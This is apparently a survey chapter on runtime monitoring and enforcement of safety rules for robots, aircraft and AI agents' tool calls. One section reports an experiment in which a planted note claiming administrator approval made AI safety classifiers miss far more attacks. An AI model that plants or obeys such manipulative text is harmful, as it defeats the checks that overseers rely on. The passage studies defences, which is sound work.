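### Events that the enforcer cannot prevent

Schneider's example of the clock points to a general problem, which Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made precise. They separate controllable actions, which an enforcer can prevent, from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two of their rules look alike but differ in this respect:

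- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

The login rule is enforceable. The enforcer observes the failure, counts ticks and refuses logins until enough time has passed. A transparent enforcer cannot enforce the delivery rule. After a request and three ticks, the trace still complies because the delivery may come before the next tick, so the enforcer has to let it continue. A fourth tick without a delivery then breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot refuse a tick. Refusing the request at the start would also violate transparency, since a prompt delivery would have made the trace compliant.

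Basin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a constraint to be enforceable. Every trace that violates the constraint must have a finite beginning that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can make compliant. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and the empty trace must comply.

The conditions apply only to traces that can occur, and a contract's assumptions limit which traces those are. People's movements are observable but not controllable, so the 0.5 m rule is not enforceable without such assumptions. Under the assumptions of the robot's contract, a violation becomes unavoidable only when the robot is commanded to keep driving at a gap where it should brake, and the enforcer can refuse that command.

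A program can carry out this check before anyone builds the enforcer. For a rule written as a deterministic finite automaton, it looks for a reachable state from which an uncontrollable event leads directly to a violation. In the automaton for the delivery rule, this is the state after a request and three ticks. Basin and colleagues show that for an LTL formula, the check needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the formula's length, although it may take exponential time. With clock-time intervals, as in MTL, the memory can also grow exponentially. For automata with an unlimited stack, no program can carry out the check in every case.

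### Enforcers that edit the trace

Some constraints can be enforced only if the enforcer can do more than halt the system. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses enforcers that can terminate a program, suppress one of its actions or insert an action on its behalf. Such an enforcer, called an edit automaton, can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Insertion makes some deadlines enforceable. If a message that hands the case to a human counts as an answer, an enforcer can send one in the 47th hour. Delay can enforce even some constraints that are not safety properties. For example, an enforcer can ensure that "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives.

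| The program attempts | The enforcer holds | The enforcer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $40 | Pay $40 | Nothing |
| Look up order 18 | Pay $40, look up order 18 | Nothing |
| Confirm | Nothing | Pay $40, look up order 18, confirm |

If the program never confirms, the payment never goes out and the released trace still satisfies the constraint. The method suits renewal properties, for which an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. On a compliant trace, the enforcer therefore keeps reaching points where it can release what it holds.

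A small change to the constraint can remove the points at which the run so far complies. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the program always makes the next payment before confirming the previous one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment onward there is always one still unconfirmed, so the run never complies at any finite point after that. An enforcer that waits for the run so far to comply would hold back the payments and confirmations forever. It could instead release each payment together with its own confirmation, but this would change the order of the actions.

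Buffering also works only if everything outside the enforcer can wait for the held actions. In the table, the program gets no details of order 18 while the enforcer holds the lookup. If the program needs those details before it can confirm, the program and the enforcer wait for each other indefinitely.

### Machines that need a command at every moment

A robot or car controller is a reactive system, which must keep responding to its surroundings and produce a command in every cycle. Withholding a steering command in a bend has the same effect as commanding the car not to turn any further. Sarwar and colleagues therefore regard halting and delaying as infeasible in such systems. Fisman and Sudit (2025) agree in *Runtime Consultants* that buffering, suppressing or delaying actions is often infeasible there. They propose a monitor that recommends the next action to a person, such as a pilot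 or surgeon, and adjusts its advice if that person does something else. This avoids the timing problem but prevents a violation only if the person follows the advice. Shields, which a later section covers, replace an unsafe action within the same cycle.

The adaptive cruise control enforcer described at the beginning also acts between cycles. Sarwar and colleagues write its constraint as a hybrid automaton, a model with a finite number of modes, such as accelerating and cruising. Differential equations describe how distance and speed change in each mode. An invariant sets the conditions for staying in the mode, and guards set the conditions for switching to another. Once a second, the enforcer receives a command and calculates how the car will move until the next one.

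| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The automaton permits the command now | Pass it on |
| The automaton does not permit the command yet | Continue the previous command and store the new one |
| The invariant is about to fail, and the automaton now permits the stored command | Issue the stored command |
| The invariant is about to fail, and no stored command is usable | Insert a command that the automaton permits |

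The car therefore always has a valid command, even while the enforcer delays another. The enforcer averaged 4.67 milliseconds per event on a laptop.

Sarwar and colleagues call a constraint enforceable if every non-violating state allows some action that leads to a non-violating state. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because their model always permits an action that changes nothing. Every state in the constraint set therefore satisfies the condition, even one outside the safe set. The condition is useful only if the designer has already built the safe set into the invariants.

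For this purpose, they calculate a maximum speed for each gap d:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2K(d − 10))

where v_f is the speed of the car in front and K is the braking limit of 6 m/s². At 19.4 m/s behind a car driving at 13.9 m/s, the formula permits a gap as small as about 25 m. The enforcer nevertheless inserted its deceleration at 70 m, because the automaton replaces the curve with four coarse segments. It was transparent with respect to the automaton but much stricter than the original 10 m rule required.

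The method also needs a hybrid automaton simple enough for a program to calculate its reachable states, which is not possible for hybrid automata in general. If the car in front brakes instead of holding its speed, the calculated gaps are too small, and the published run does not test this case.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some of a software agent's actions are irreversible, but the agent can usually wait a few seconds for permission. The preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that decide on each tool call before it takes effect. A gate bases its decision on the actions already carried out, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no predicates. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another.

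Ray first assumes that the predicates are always answered correctly and calls a finite trace a good prefix if it contains no irreparable violation. Under this assumption, a gate can enforce a constraint soundly and transparently if and only if the constraint is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. The gate does so by blocking every action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one.

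No gate, even one that makes random decisions, can be both sound and transparent for a constraint that is not a safety property. Some infinite trace violates such a constraint even though each of its finite beginnings could still have a compliant continuation. If an agent proposes the actions of this trace one by one, a transparent gate must allow each action, because the trace up to and including that action could still become compliant. The gate therefore allows the whole violating trace and is not sound.

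"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is Ray's example. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has these options:

- If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever follows, the constraint is violated and the money is gone.
- If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to pay and then confirm.
- If it substitutes a different action, it also changes a compliant trace, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

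An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by holding the payment, but this works only if a delayed payment is as good as a prompt one. Holding the payment fails when the recipient can confirm only after receiving the money. A team can instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property, or split the payment into a reservation that the company can cancel and a final transfer that needs confirmation.

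### A spending cap, and rules that nobody can check in advance

A gate can also enforce rules about sums. One of Ray's rules caps the total that an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if it would not push that total over the cap. With a cap of $500, the gate would decide as follows.

| Day | Proposed transfer | Already sent | Total if allowed | Decision |
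|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $300 to Ann | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| Monday | $250 to Ben | $0 | $250 | Allow |
| Monday | $250 to Ann | $300 | $550 | Block |
| Monday | $200 to Ann | $300 | $500 | Allow |
| Tuesday | $250 to Ann | $0 | $250 | Allow |

The blocked transfer does not count towards Ann's total because no money moved. Each day has its own counter, so there is no reset at midnight. The date has to come from a trusted clock, and the names have to be reliable, because Ann would have two caps if she appeared under two account names.

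Teams also want to check a rule before using it, for instance to see whether it can ever block anything. A cap with a misplaced condition might never apply. Ray shows that no program can answer this question for every rule in a language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so for any given program, someone could write a rule that is broken exactly when the program halts. A checker for these rules would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

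The question becomes decidable if counters can only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counters are independent of everyone else's. All totals above the cap are then equivalent, which leaves finitely many cases to examine. The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, because the transfers to the first recipient whose total exceeds the cap are a violation on their own. Daily caps, rate limits and "send nothing after access is revoked" meet these restrictions. Rules that compare two counters are excluded because the difference between the counters can go down as well as up.

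Even when such a check is impossible, a gate can enforce the rule by updating the counters at each step. The only drawback is that the team cannot find out in advance whether the rule has any effect.

### Predicates that only a classifier can judge

A program cannot look up whether an e-mail contains personal data. If a rule forbids sending such data to people outside an approved list, the gate has to rely on a fallible classifier, often another language model. The miss rate is the probability that the gate allows a violating action, and the false-block rate is the probability that it blocks a compliant one.

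Suppose a classifier rates e-mails as low, medium or high risk. It rates 5% of violating e-mails as low, 25% as medium and 70% as high. For compliant e-mails, the corresponding figures are 80%, 15% and 5%.

| The gate blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 5% |
| Medium and high | 5% | 20% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to this choice. For a fixed mix of proposed actions and fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. A gate achieves this rate by blocking the actions whose ratings are most common among violations relative to compliant actions. With the same ratings, it can then reduce misses only by making more false blocks. More information, such as earlier correspondence with the recipient, may reduce both kinds of error.

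Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a gate has an independent 1% chance of missing each violation and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Ray tested 23 classifiers on 97 harmless instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Ray set each classifier's threshold using half of the examples and measured errors on the other half. With a target miss rate of 10%, the language model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5%, every classifier's gate had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 examples of violations to support that target and half of the 35 attack goals is only 17 or 18. The examples were bare instructions without the context of a real tool call, so the figures do not predict error rates in service.

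The trade-off holds only if nobody manipulates what the classifier reads. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 classifiers.

It also assumes that blocking an action does not affect what the agent proposes next. To test this, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate and again with each of two gates.

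| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Smaller model (3 billion parameters) | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Larger model (7 billion parameters) | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller model's gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The larger model's gate did little damage to the agent's work, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller model's gate, and five succeeded only with it. Blocking had changed the agent's later behaviour, so a team has to measure a gate's effect by running the agent again with the gate in place, rather than by replaying old logs through the gate.

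## Generating the monitor and checking its code

Once a team has established that a finite trace can reveal a violation, it needs a program that detects one. Programmers can write this monitor by hand, but even short rules about time are awkward to code. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues compare a handwritten monitor with an RTLola specification for one such rule in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*: after a command to climb, an aircraft's altitude must rise over three consecutive altimeter readings within one second.

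The RTLola version needs two definitions and a trigger. The handwritten version takes about 40 lines of pseudocode, including a separate thread that sleeps for a second, then checks a variable. It also contains an error that the paper does not mention. The program recalculates the variable at every reading, so an aircraft that climbs promptly but levels off before the second is over sets off a false alarm. A generator avoids such errors because it derives the code from the rule by a fixed procedure, although the generator can have bugs of its own.

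### Translating a formula into an automaton

A common procedure turns the formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and a table giving the next state for every input. For the past-time version of the warehouse rule, three states are enough. In "normal" the robot may drive at any speed, in "alert" it must stay slow, and once the monitor enters "violated" it stays there.

| Current state | Input | Next state |
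|---|---|---|
| Normal | No person | Normal |
| Normal | Person, slow mode on | Alert |
| Normal | Person, slow mode off | Violated |
| Alert | Clear report and no person | Normal |
| Alert | Anything else, slow mode on | Alert |
| Alert | Anything else, slow mode off | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

The monitor looks up one row per step. In the following run, the three digits stand for person, slow and clear, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

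| Step | Input | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | Normal |
| 2 | 110 | Alert |
| 3 | 010 | Alert |
| 4 | 000 | Violated |

At the fourth step nobody is in view, but no clear report has arrived since the detection, so the robot should not have left slow mode. If the fourth input had been 001, the automaton would have returned to normal.

The table also helps reviewers find mistakes. In the automaton for the first LTL version of the rule, a clear report always leads to "normal", even with a person in view, and this is easier to see in a table than in the formula.

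For LTL formulas in general, tools can build a monitor with the three verdicts true, false and inconclusive as follows:

1. Translate the formula and its negation into two automata that accept infinite traces.
2. In each automaton, delete the states from which it can no longer accept any trace.
3. Replace each automaton with one whose states are sets of the remaining states, so that every input leads to exactly one set.
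4. Run both on the same trace. If the automaton for the formula reaches the empty set, no continuation can satisfy the formula and the verdict is false. If the automaton for the negation reaches it, the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

The first and third steps can each cause exponential growth, so in the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short safety rules usually produce small tables. The tool does all this work before the robot starts, and each monitoring step afterwards takes the same amount of time.

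### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression needs no table. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.

| Part of the formula | What remains after the step |
|---|---|
| A predicate | True or false, as observed |
| X x | x |
| G x | What remains of x, and also G x |
| F x | What remains of x, or else F x |
| x W y | What remains of y, or else what remains of x together with x W y |

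The safer LTL version of the warehouse rule is R = G (person → (slow ∧ X (slow W clear))). On the same four inputs, progression gives these results:

| Step | Input | Remaining obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | R |
| 2 | 110 | (slow W clear) ∧ R |
| 3 | 010 | (slow W clear) ∧ R |
| 4 | 000 | False |

The three different results correspond to the states normal, alert and violated. Progression in effect builds only the part of the automaton that the run reaches, as the run reaches it. This suits rules about data, such as the refund agent's order numbers, because the monitor can create an obligation for order 17 when that order appears. A finite table would need to list every possible order in advance.

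However, the monitor has to simplify formulas while the system runs. If a person stays in view for another hundred steps, each step adds a copy of "slow W clear", and the formula grows unless the monitor merges the copies. Simple rewriting can also miss contradictions. Suppose the remaining obligation is F charger ∧ G ¬charger, which requires the robot to reach its charger and never to reach it. As long as the robot stays away from the charger, this formula doesn't change and the monitor reports nothing. An automaton built by the four steps above would report "false" at once.

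### Rules about the past and rules about the future

For past-time formulas, the monitor needs neither a table nor rewriting, because each past operator depends only on the current step and its own previous value:

x S y now = y now ∨ (x now ∧ x S y at the previous step)

O x now = x now ∨ O x at the previous step

H x now = x now ∧ H x at the previous step

The monitor stores one yes-or-no value for each past operator and updates the innermost operators first. A rule with ten such operators needs ten bits, however long the robot runs.

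Constraints that refer to clock time can increase the memory a monitor needs. The monitor needs only the time of the latest detection to check whether a person has appeared in the last five seconds, but it may have to store many detection times to check whether one appeared between two and five seconds ago, because each recent detection will enter that interval later.

A monitor must wait to evaluate a rule about the future. For example, the earlier rule requires the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s within 1.8 s of detecting a person. Its STL margin is the largest value of 0.5 m/s minus the robot's speed during that time. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) describes a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that gives the lowest and highest final margins that any continuation of the data so far could produce. The table shows these limits for a robot that starts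 at 2 m/s and, because of dust on the floor, brakes at only 0.5 m/s² after the usual 0.3 s delay.

| Time since detection | Speed | Possible final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s | −1.5 to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 1.75 m/s | −1.25 to 0.5 m/s |
| 1.8 s | 1.25 m/s | −0.75 m/s |

Until the deadline, the robot could still slow down in time, so the monitor cannot report a violation. By the deadline, the robot has driven about 3 m.

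The longest possible wait is the formula's horizon, which the tool calculates by adding the upper time limits of nested operators. For example, "Within 1.8 s, the robot becomes slow and then stays slow for 3 s" has a horizon of 4.8 s. Monitors for stream languages can also have to wait. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that in Lola, the simpler language on which RTLola builds, a stream can refer to the next value of another stream, and the monitor then has to delay the output and any alarm that depends on it.

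Rules that trigger an intervention should therefore avoid future operators where possible. The stopping-distance rule has a horizon of zero and gives a verdict at every sample. The 1.8 s rule is better for reporting afterwards that the brakes are weak.

### Fixed memory in RTLola

RTLola's tools calculate in advance how much memory a specification needs. For each stream, they reserve space for enough earlier values to cover the furthest reference back. Sliding windows are harder because the number of readings that will arrive in, say, three seconds is unpredictable.

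Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, solve this by dividing each window into buckets, one for each interval between consecutive calculations. In their example, the monitor calculates the average speed over the last three seconds, and it does so every second. Readings of 10.0 and 10.1 arrive in the first second and a reading of 9.9 arrives in the third.

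| Second | Sum in bucket | Readings in bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Total | 30.0 | 3 |

The average is 30.0/3 = 10.0, the same result the monitor would get from the individual readings. The monitor stores only three pairs of numbers, even if the sensor sends thousands of readings. Similarly, the earlier check that a sensor delivers about 600 readings a minute needs only 60 counts.

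This works for counts, sums, minimums, maximums, averages and integrals, because the monitor can calculate them from partial results. Schirmer and colleagues note that a median can't be calculated this way, so the monitor would need to keep every reading in the window. They also describe stream templates, which create a new stream for each waypoint that arrives during the flight. If the number of waypoints is unlimited, so are memory use and running time. A team can restore the bound by limiting how many streams may be open at once, but must then decide what happens at the limit. For the refund agent, the safe choice is to refuse new refunds, since ignoring them would let them through unchecked.

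### From a Copilot specification to C

Copilot, the stream language that NASA's requirements tool can target, generates monitors in C. NASA has used it on experimental drones and rovers. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate the process with a thermostat. A probe delivers one byte per step, with 0 to 255 representing −50 to 100 °C. The specification converts each byte to degrees, averages the last five temperatures, and calls a function to turn the heating on if the average is below 18 °C or off if it is above 21 °C. The five stored temperatures start at 19.5 °C.

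Copilot first replaces all helper definitions with their contents. It then checks that every stream depends only on past and present values and needs only a limited history, so the monitor can run step by step in constant memory. Finally, it generates the C code. The temperature stream becomes a ring buffer, an array of five numbers in which each new value overwrites the oldest. A function called "step" calculates the average, calls the heating functions if necessary, stores the new temperature and advances the index. Programmers link this code into their application, write the heating functions themselves and call "step" at regular intervals.

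| Call | New reading | Average that the code checks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, or 38.2 °C | 19.5 °C | None |
| 2 | 95, or 5.9 °C | 23.2 °C | Heating off |
| 3 | Next reading | 20.5 °C | None |

The hot reading arrives with the first call but affects the average only at the second, because the specification averages the stored values, which do not yet include the new reading. This delay hardly matters for a thermostat. If a monitor on the warehouse robot used a stored distance in the same way and ran ten times a second, it would react 0.1 s later. At 2 m/s, the stopping threshold for a person standing still would have to increase by 0.2 m.

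### Proving that the C code matches the specification

A reader can compare the thermostat specification with its C code by eye, but real monitors are much longer. One solution is to prove once that the compiler is always correct. Researchers did this for Lustre, a related language, but such proofs usually take several years. Scott and colleagues instead spent just under a year building CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated program separately.

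CopilotVerifier translates the specification into logical formulas that describe one step of its streams. It then compiles the C code into the intermediate language of the Clang compiler and runs it symbolically, with unknowns in place of numbers. This gives a second set of formulas, which describes the effect of one call to "step" on the program's memory. To compare the two, the verifier uses a relation between a stream s and its ring buffer of length k:

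s(n + i) = buffer[(index + i) mod k] for i = 0, …, k − 1

Here n is the current time step. The relation requires the buffer, read from its current index, to contain the same k values as the stream. The proof has two parts:

1. The relation holds at the start. For the thermostat, this means checking five initial values.
2. If the relation holds before a step, it also holds afterwards, and both versions call the same functions with the same arguments. The verifier also checks that the C code never reads or writes outside its arrays.

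By induction, the two versions agree at every step for every input. Computer scientists call this step-by-step correspondence a bisimulation. For the second part of the thermostat proof, the verifier generates 44 small claims, 30 of them about array positions, and passes them to a solver.

Scott and colleagues ran the verifier on Copilot's test examples and found several bugs in the compiler. Some of the generated programs accessed memory outside the stream buffers, and others did not compile. The C version of the sign function returned 1 for an input of 0, although the specification language defines the result as 0. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs. Ordinary tests might have caught the sign error, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors, which had gone unnoticed for a long time.

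The verifier also checked a monitor that warns a drone when it comes too close to another aircraft, proving the only substantial claim in less than a second. NASA's Langley Research Center used the verifier for drone monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team combined the proof with random tests of the monitors for running time, memory use and crashes.

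Such a proof has conditions, and some of them concern the application around the monitor:

- The functions that programmers write to respond to an alarm must not alter the monitor's memory. The verifier never sees these functions.
- If the specification adds 1 to a whole number from a sensor, the result can overflow at the largest possible value, and the proof fails. The user can declare that this value never occurs, but the verifier then assumes the declaration without checking it, and the application has to make sure it is true.
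- The verifier checks code that Clang has compiled without optimisation. A team that optimises the code for its drone relies on the compiler to preserve the meaning.
- By default, the verifier checks only that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. If the compiler calculates 150/255 in advance and the specification does not, the proof can fail although the code is correct.

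RTLola's developers use a similar approach. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a compiler that translates Lola into the programming language Rust and adds annotations. A program called Viper uses these annotations to prove that the monitor's memory matches the meaning of the specification.

### Software and hardware monitors

A software monitor is cheap to install and easy to change. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) describes a simulation in which monitors added almost no overhead, as in the tests with the nuclear-inspection rover. The overhead barely changed with longer missions. But the simulation ran on a four-core laptop processor with 16 GB of memory, and the monitors only observed. On a small flight computer, a monitor that shares the processor with the controller could delay the controller's commands.

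Engineers can avoid this by putting the monitor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can configure after manufacture. The monitor then has its own memory and processing, and it can evaluate independent rules at the same time. The two RTLola papers by Baumeister and colleagues report the following measurements.

| Monitor on an FPGA | Time per event | Power under load |
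|---|---|---|
| Sensor checks for a simulated drone | 4.28 µs | 1.62 W |
| Checks of network traffic | 3.2 µs | 1.57 W |
| 512 independent command checks in parallel | At most 3.77 µs | 1.582 W |
| The same checks one after another | 43.83 µs | 1.581 W |
| Three specifications for an unmanned helicopter | Not reported | At most 2.1 W |

At the highest input rate, the sequential version of the 512 checks lost 89% of the events, while the parallel version processed them all. The warehouse robot does not need this speed, because it moves less than a hundredth of a millimetre in 4.28 µs. The better reasons to use an FPGA on the robot are that the monitor cannot slow the controller down and that engineers know its power and memory needs in advance.

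R2U2 is another monitor that runs on FPGAs. Its developers first designed it for a NASA electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. It checks formulas in a form of LTL with time limits, such as "after a take-off command, the aircraft reaches 600 feet within 40 seconds". A probabilistic model then uses the verdicts to estimate which component has failed. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), R2U2 needed no extra hardware or changes to the flight software because it ran on an FPGA that the aircraft already carried and only read the data passing over the system bus. R2U2 also has a software version. Schirmer and colleagues describe how engineers compile assume-guarantee contracts into R2U2 configurations for NASA's Lunar Gateway space station project.

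The helicopter in the table is superARTIS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) tested its monitor by replaying recorded flights with the same control computer and timing as in the air. None of the three specifications needed more than 600 bytes of memory. The monitor detected all 12 times the aircraft had crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary of the permitted area. The tests did not show how well a response would have worked, because the monitor could not influence the aircraft.

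The published geofence specification raises no alarm when an aircraft crosses the boundary flying exactly east or west. It calculates the slope of the flight path by dividing the change in longitude by the change in latitude, and it skips the calculation when the latitude does not change, to avoid dividing by zero. The network specification in the other paper should add up the data sent to one server, but two branches are swapped, so it adds up all the other traffic. Proving that the circuit matches its specification would not detect either error, but testing the specifications on example traces with agreed verdicts could.

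### Where to attach the monitor

A monitor can check only the data it receives, so its position limits which rules it can evaluate. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish five levels, adding the mission and the whole operation to the item, system and aircraft levels of aviation standards. The same levels work for the warehouse robot.

| Level | Example for an aircraft | Example for the warehouse robot |
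|---|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner delivers a value every second | The range finder delivers ten readings a second |
| System | Measured acceleration matches the change in speed | The camera and the scanner agree about the distance |
| Aircraft, or whole robot | The aircraft climbs within a second of a command | The robot slows down after a brake command |
| Mission | The aircraft visits its waypoints in the right order | The battery will last until the delivery |
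| Operation | The aircraft lands within 30 s if an emergency helicopter arrives | The robot stays in its permitted aisles |

Monitors at the lower levels can give earlier warnings, but only of faults that somebody anticipated. A monitor at the operation level detects that the robot has left its aisle, whatever the cause, but perhaps too late. Comparing two sources is particularly useful for learned components. In a flight test, Schirmer used an RTLola monitor to check a learned object detector against a conventional laser-based one before an unmanned aircraft landed. This check reduced false detections.

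The monitor can run on the same computer as the system or on a separate one. On the same computer, it can read internal data and shares the system's clock, but a crash can affect both the monitor and the system. A separate monitor keeps running if the main computer crashes, but it receives less data and has to synchronise its clock. On superARTIS, the engineers connected the FPGA to the data logger, which already collected all position data and had spare capacity.

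In robots that use ROS, a monitor can subscribe to a message channel like any other program. This adds no delay to the messages, but the monitor cannot stop a dangerous command. To intercept commands, engineers redirect the planner's output to a new channel and let the monitor forward only permitted messages to the motors. The monitor's processing time then adds to the robot's reaction time. If the monitor crashes, the motors receive no commands, so the motors must be set to stop the robot when commands cease. Engineers must also prevent other programs from sending commands directly to the motors.

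A monitor that covers only channels misses communication through services, in which one program sends a request and waits for the reply. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) extends a widely used ROS monitoring tool to cover services.

### Dropped and late messages

Messages can get lost or arrive in the wrong order, particularly over a wireless network. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete stream as complete can miss violations or report false ones.

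| Fault | Effect on the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The message about a person is lost | It does not require slow mode | Missed violation if the robot drives fast |
| A clear report is lost | It keeps requiring slow mode | False alarm when the robot speeds up |
| An old clear report arrives late, after a new person has stepped behind a shelf | It stops requiring slow mode too early | Missed violation if the robot speeds up |

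ROSMonitoring 2.0 can sort messages by publication time in ROS 1, but not yet in ROS 2, provided that messages within each channel arrive in order. Before processing a message, the monitor must wait until every other channel has delivered a later one, because an earlier message could still be on its way. A channel that rarely sends messages can therefore delay the verdict, and this delay adds to an enforcer's reaction time.

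Another approach is to calculate with incomplete input. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a third truth value, "unknown", for whatever the monitor has not yet received. Suppose the second message of the earlier run, 110, is delayed.

| Step | Input | Must the robot be slow? | Verdict for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | No | No violation |
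| 2 | Missing | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 | 010 | Unknown | No violation |
| 4 | 000 | Unknown | Unknown |

At the third step the robot is slow, so it complies whether or not a person appeared earlier. At the fourth step the verdict depends on the missing message, and the monitor can change that verdict to "violation" once the message arrives. Depending on the rule, the prototype by Basin and colleagues processed hundreds to thousands of events per second. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) describes an earlier monitor by Colombo and Falcone that handles late messages by rewriting formulas, but only for plain LTL.

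For a report written at the end of the day, the monitor can wait until the gaps close. An enforcer has to choose an action immediately, so it should keep the warehouse robot slow, as it would if a detector reported "unknown". The monitor can also fail to send an alarm. On superARTIS, it checks some rules at fixed times but sends the result only when the next data arrive. If the connection from the logger fails completely, the monitor may detect that GPS readings have stopped but never report it. The program that receives the alarms should therefore expect a regular message from the monitor and treat a missing message as a fault.

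## Switching to a backup controller

When a monitor signals that the warehouse robot is about to come too close to someone, another part of the system has to take over. The simplest arrangement, the Simplex architecture, switches between the primary controller and a backup controller that has a single, easily verified task, such as stopping.

### The parts and the safety argument

Hobbs and colleagues describe four parts between the sensors and the machine.

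| Part | Task | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Proposes the next command | A learned route planner |
| Backup controller | Continuously calculates a safe response | Braking in a straight line to a stop |
| Monitor | Tests whether the safe response will still be possible | Comparing the gap with the stopping distance |
| Decision logic | Passes on one of the two commands | A switch in front of the motors |

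The switch replaces the whole command, whereas a safety filter changes a command as little as safety allows.

At each check, the monitor tries out the proposed command on a model of the robot. Let F(x, u) be the state that the robot reaches by the next check if it is now in state x and carries out command u. The decision logic then follows this rule:

send u_primary if F(x, u_primary) ∈ C_S, and otherwise send u_backup

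Engineers choose C_S to be a safe set that the robot never leaves under the backup controller. Suppose the robot is in C_S now. If the decision logic passes on the primary controller's command, the robot will still be in C_S at the next check, because the monitor has just tested this. If it sends the backup command, the robot stays in C_S because of how the set was chosen. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the robot stays in C_S however the primary controller chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random.

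The argument has several premises:

1. The robot is in the safe set when the system starts.
2. The backup controller keeps the robot in the safe set with the brakes and motors it actually has.
3. The model predicts the next state correctly for every possible command, and the robot also satisfies the constraint between checks.
4. The monitor receives the true state in time.
5. The checks run on schedule, and the switch works every time.
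6. The primary controller cannot reach the motors by another route or alter the monitor.
7. People and objects around the robot behave as the contract assumes.

The conclusion therefore covers any command the primary controller sends, but not everything else it might do. For example, a planner that uses up the processor's time can delay the next check and violate the fifth premise, even if it sends no dangerous commands. This is a good reason to run the monitor on separate hardware.

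Engineers can relax the second premise if the monitor checks each backup plan before relying on it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that even an unverified program, such as a neural network, can then propose the plans. The system stores the latest plan that passed the check, and if the program fails to find a new one, the machine follows the stored plan to its end. Engineers then need to verify the program that checks the plans instead of the backup controller.

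### A safe set in advance or a prediction at each check

The monitor must determine whether a state is in the safe set. Engineers can calculate the set before operation and store it as a formula or table. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check and test whether it stays within the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues call the first method explicit and the second implicit.

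A simulation can only cover a finite time, so the manoeuvre must end in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. For the warehouse robot, this backup set contains the states in which it is standing still at least 0.5 m from everyone. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in a clear area. A spacecraft approaching another can end its manoeuvre in an orbit that keeps the two apart without any thrust.

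| | Safe set calculated in advance | Prediction at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Work before operation | Often impractical for complicated machines | A backup manoeuvre and a small backup set |
| Work at each check | Evaluating a formula or looking up a table | Simulating the whole manoeuvre |
| Conservatism | The calculated set may be much too small | Usually less, if the simulation runs long enough |
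| Change in the machine or its surroundings | Engineers may have to recalculate the set | The monitor uses new values at the next check |
| Dependence on the model | Errors are built into the set | Errors grow with the length of the prediction |

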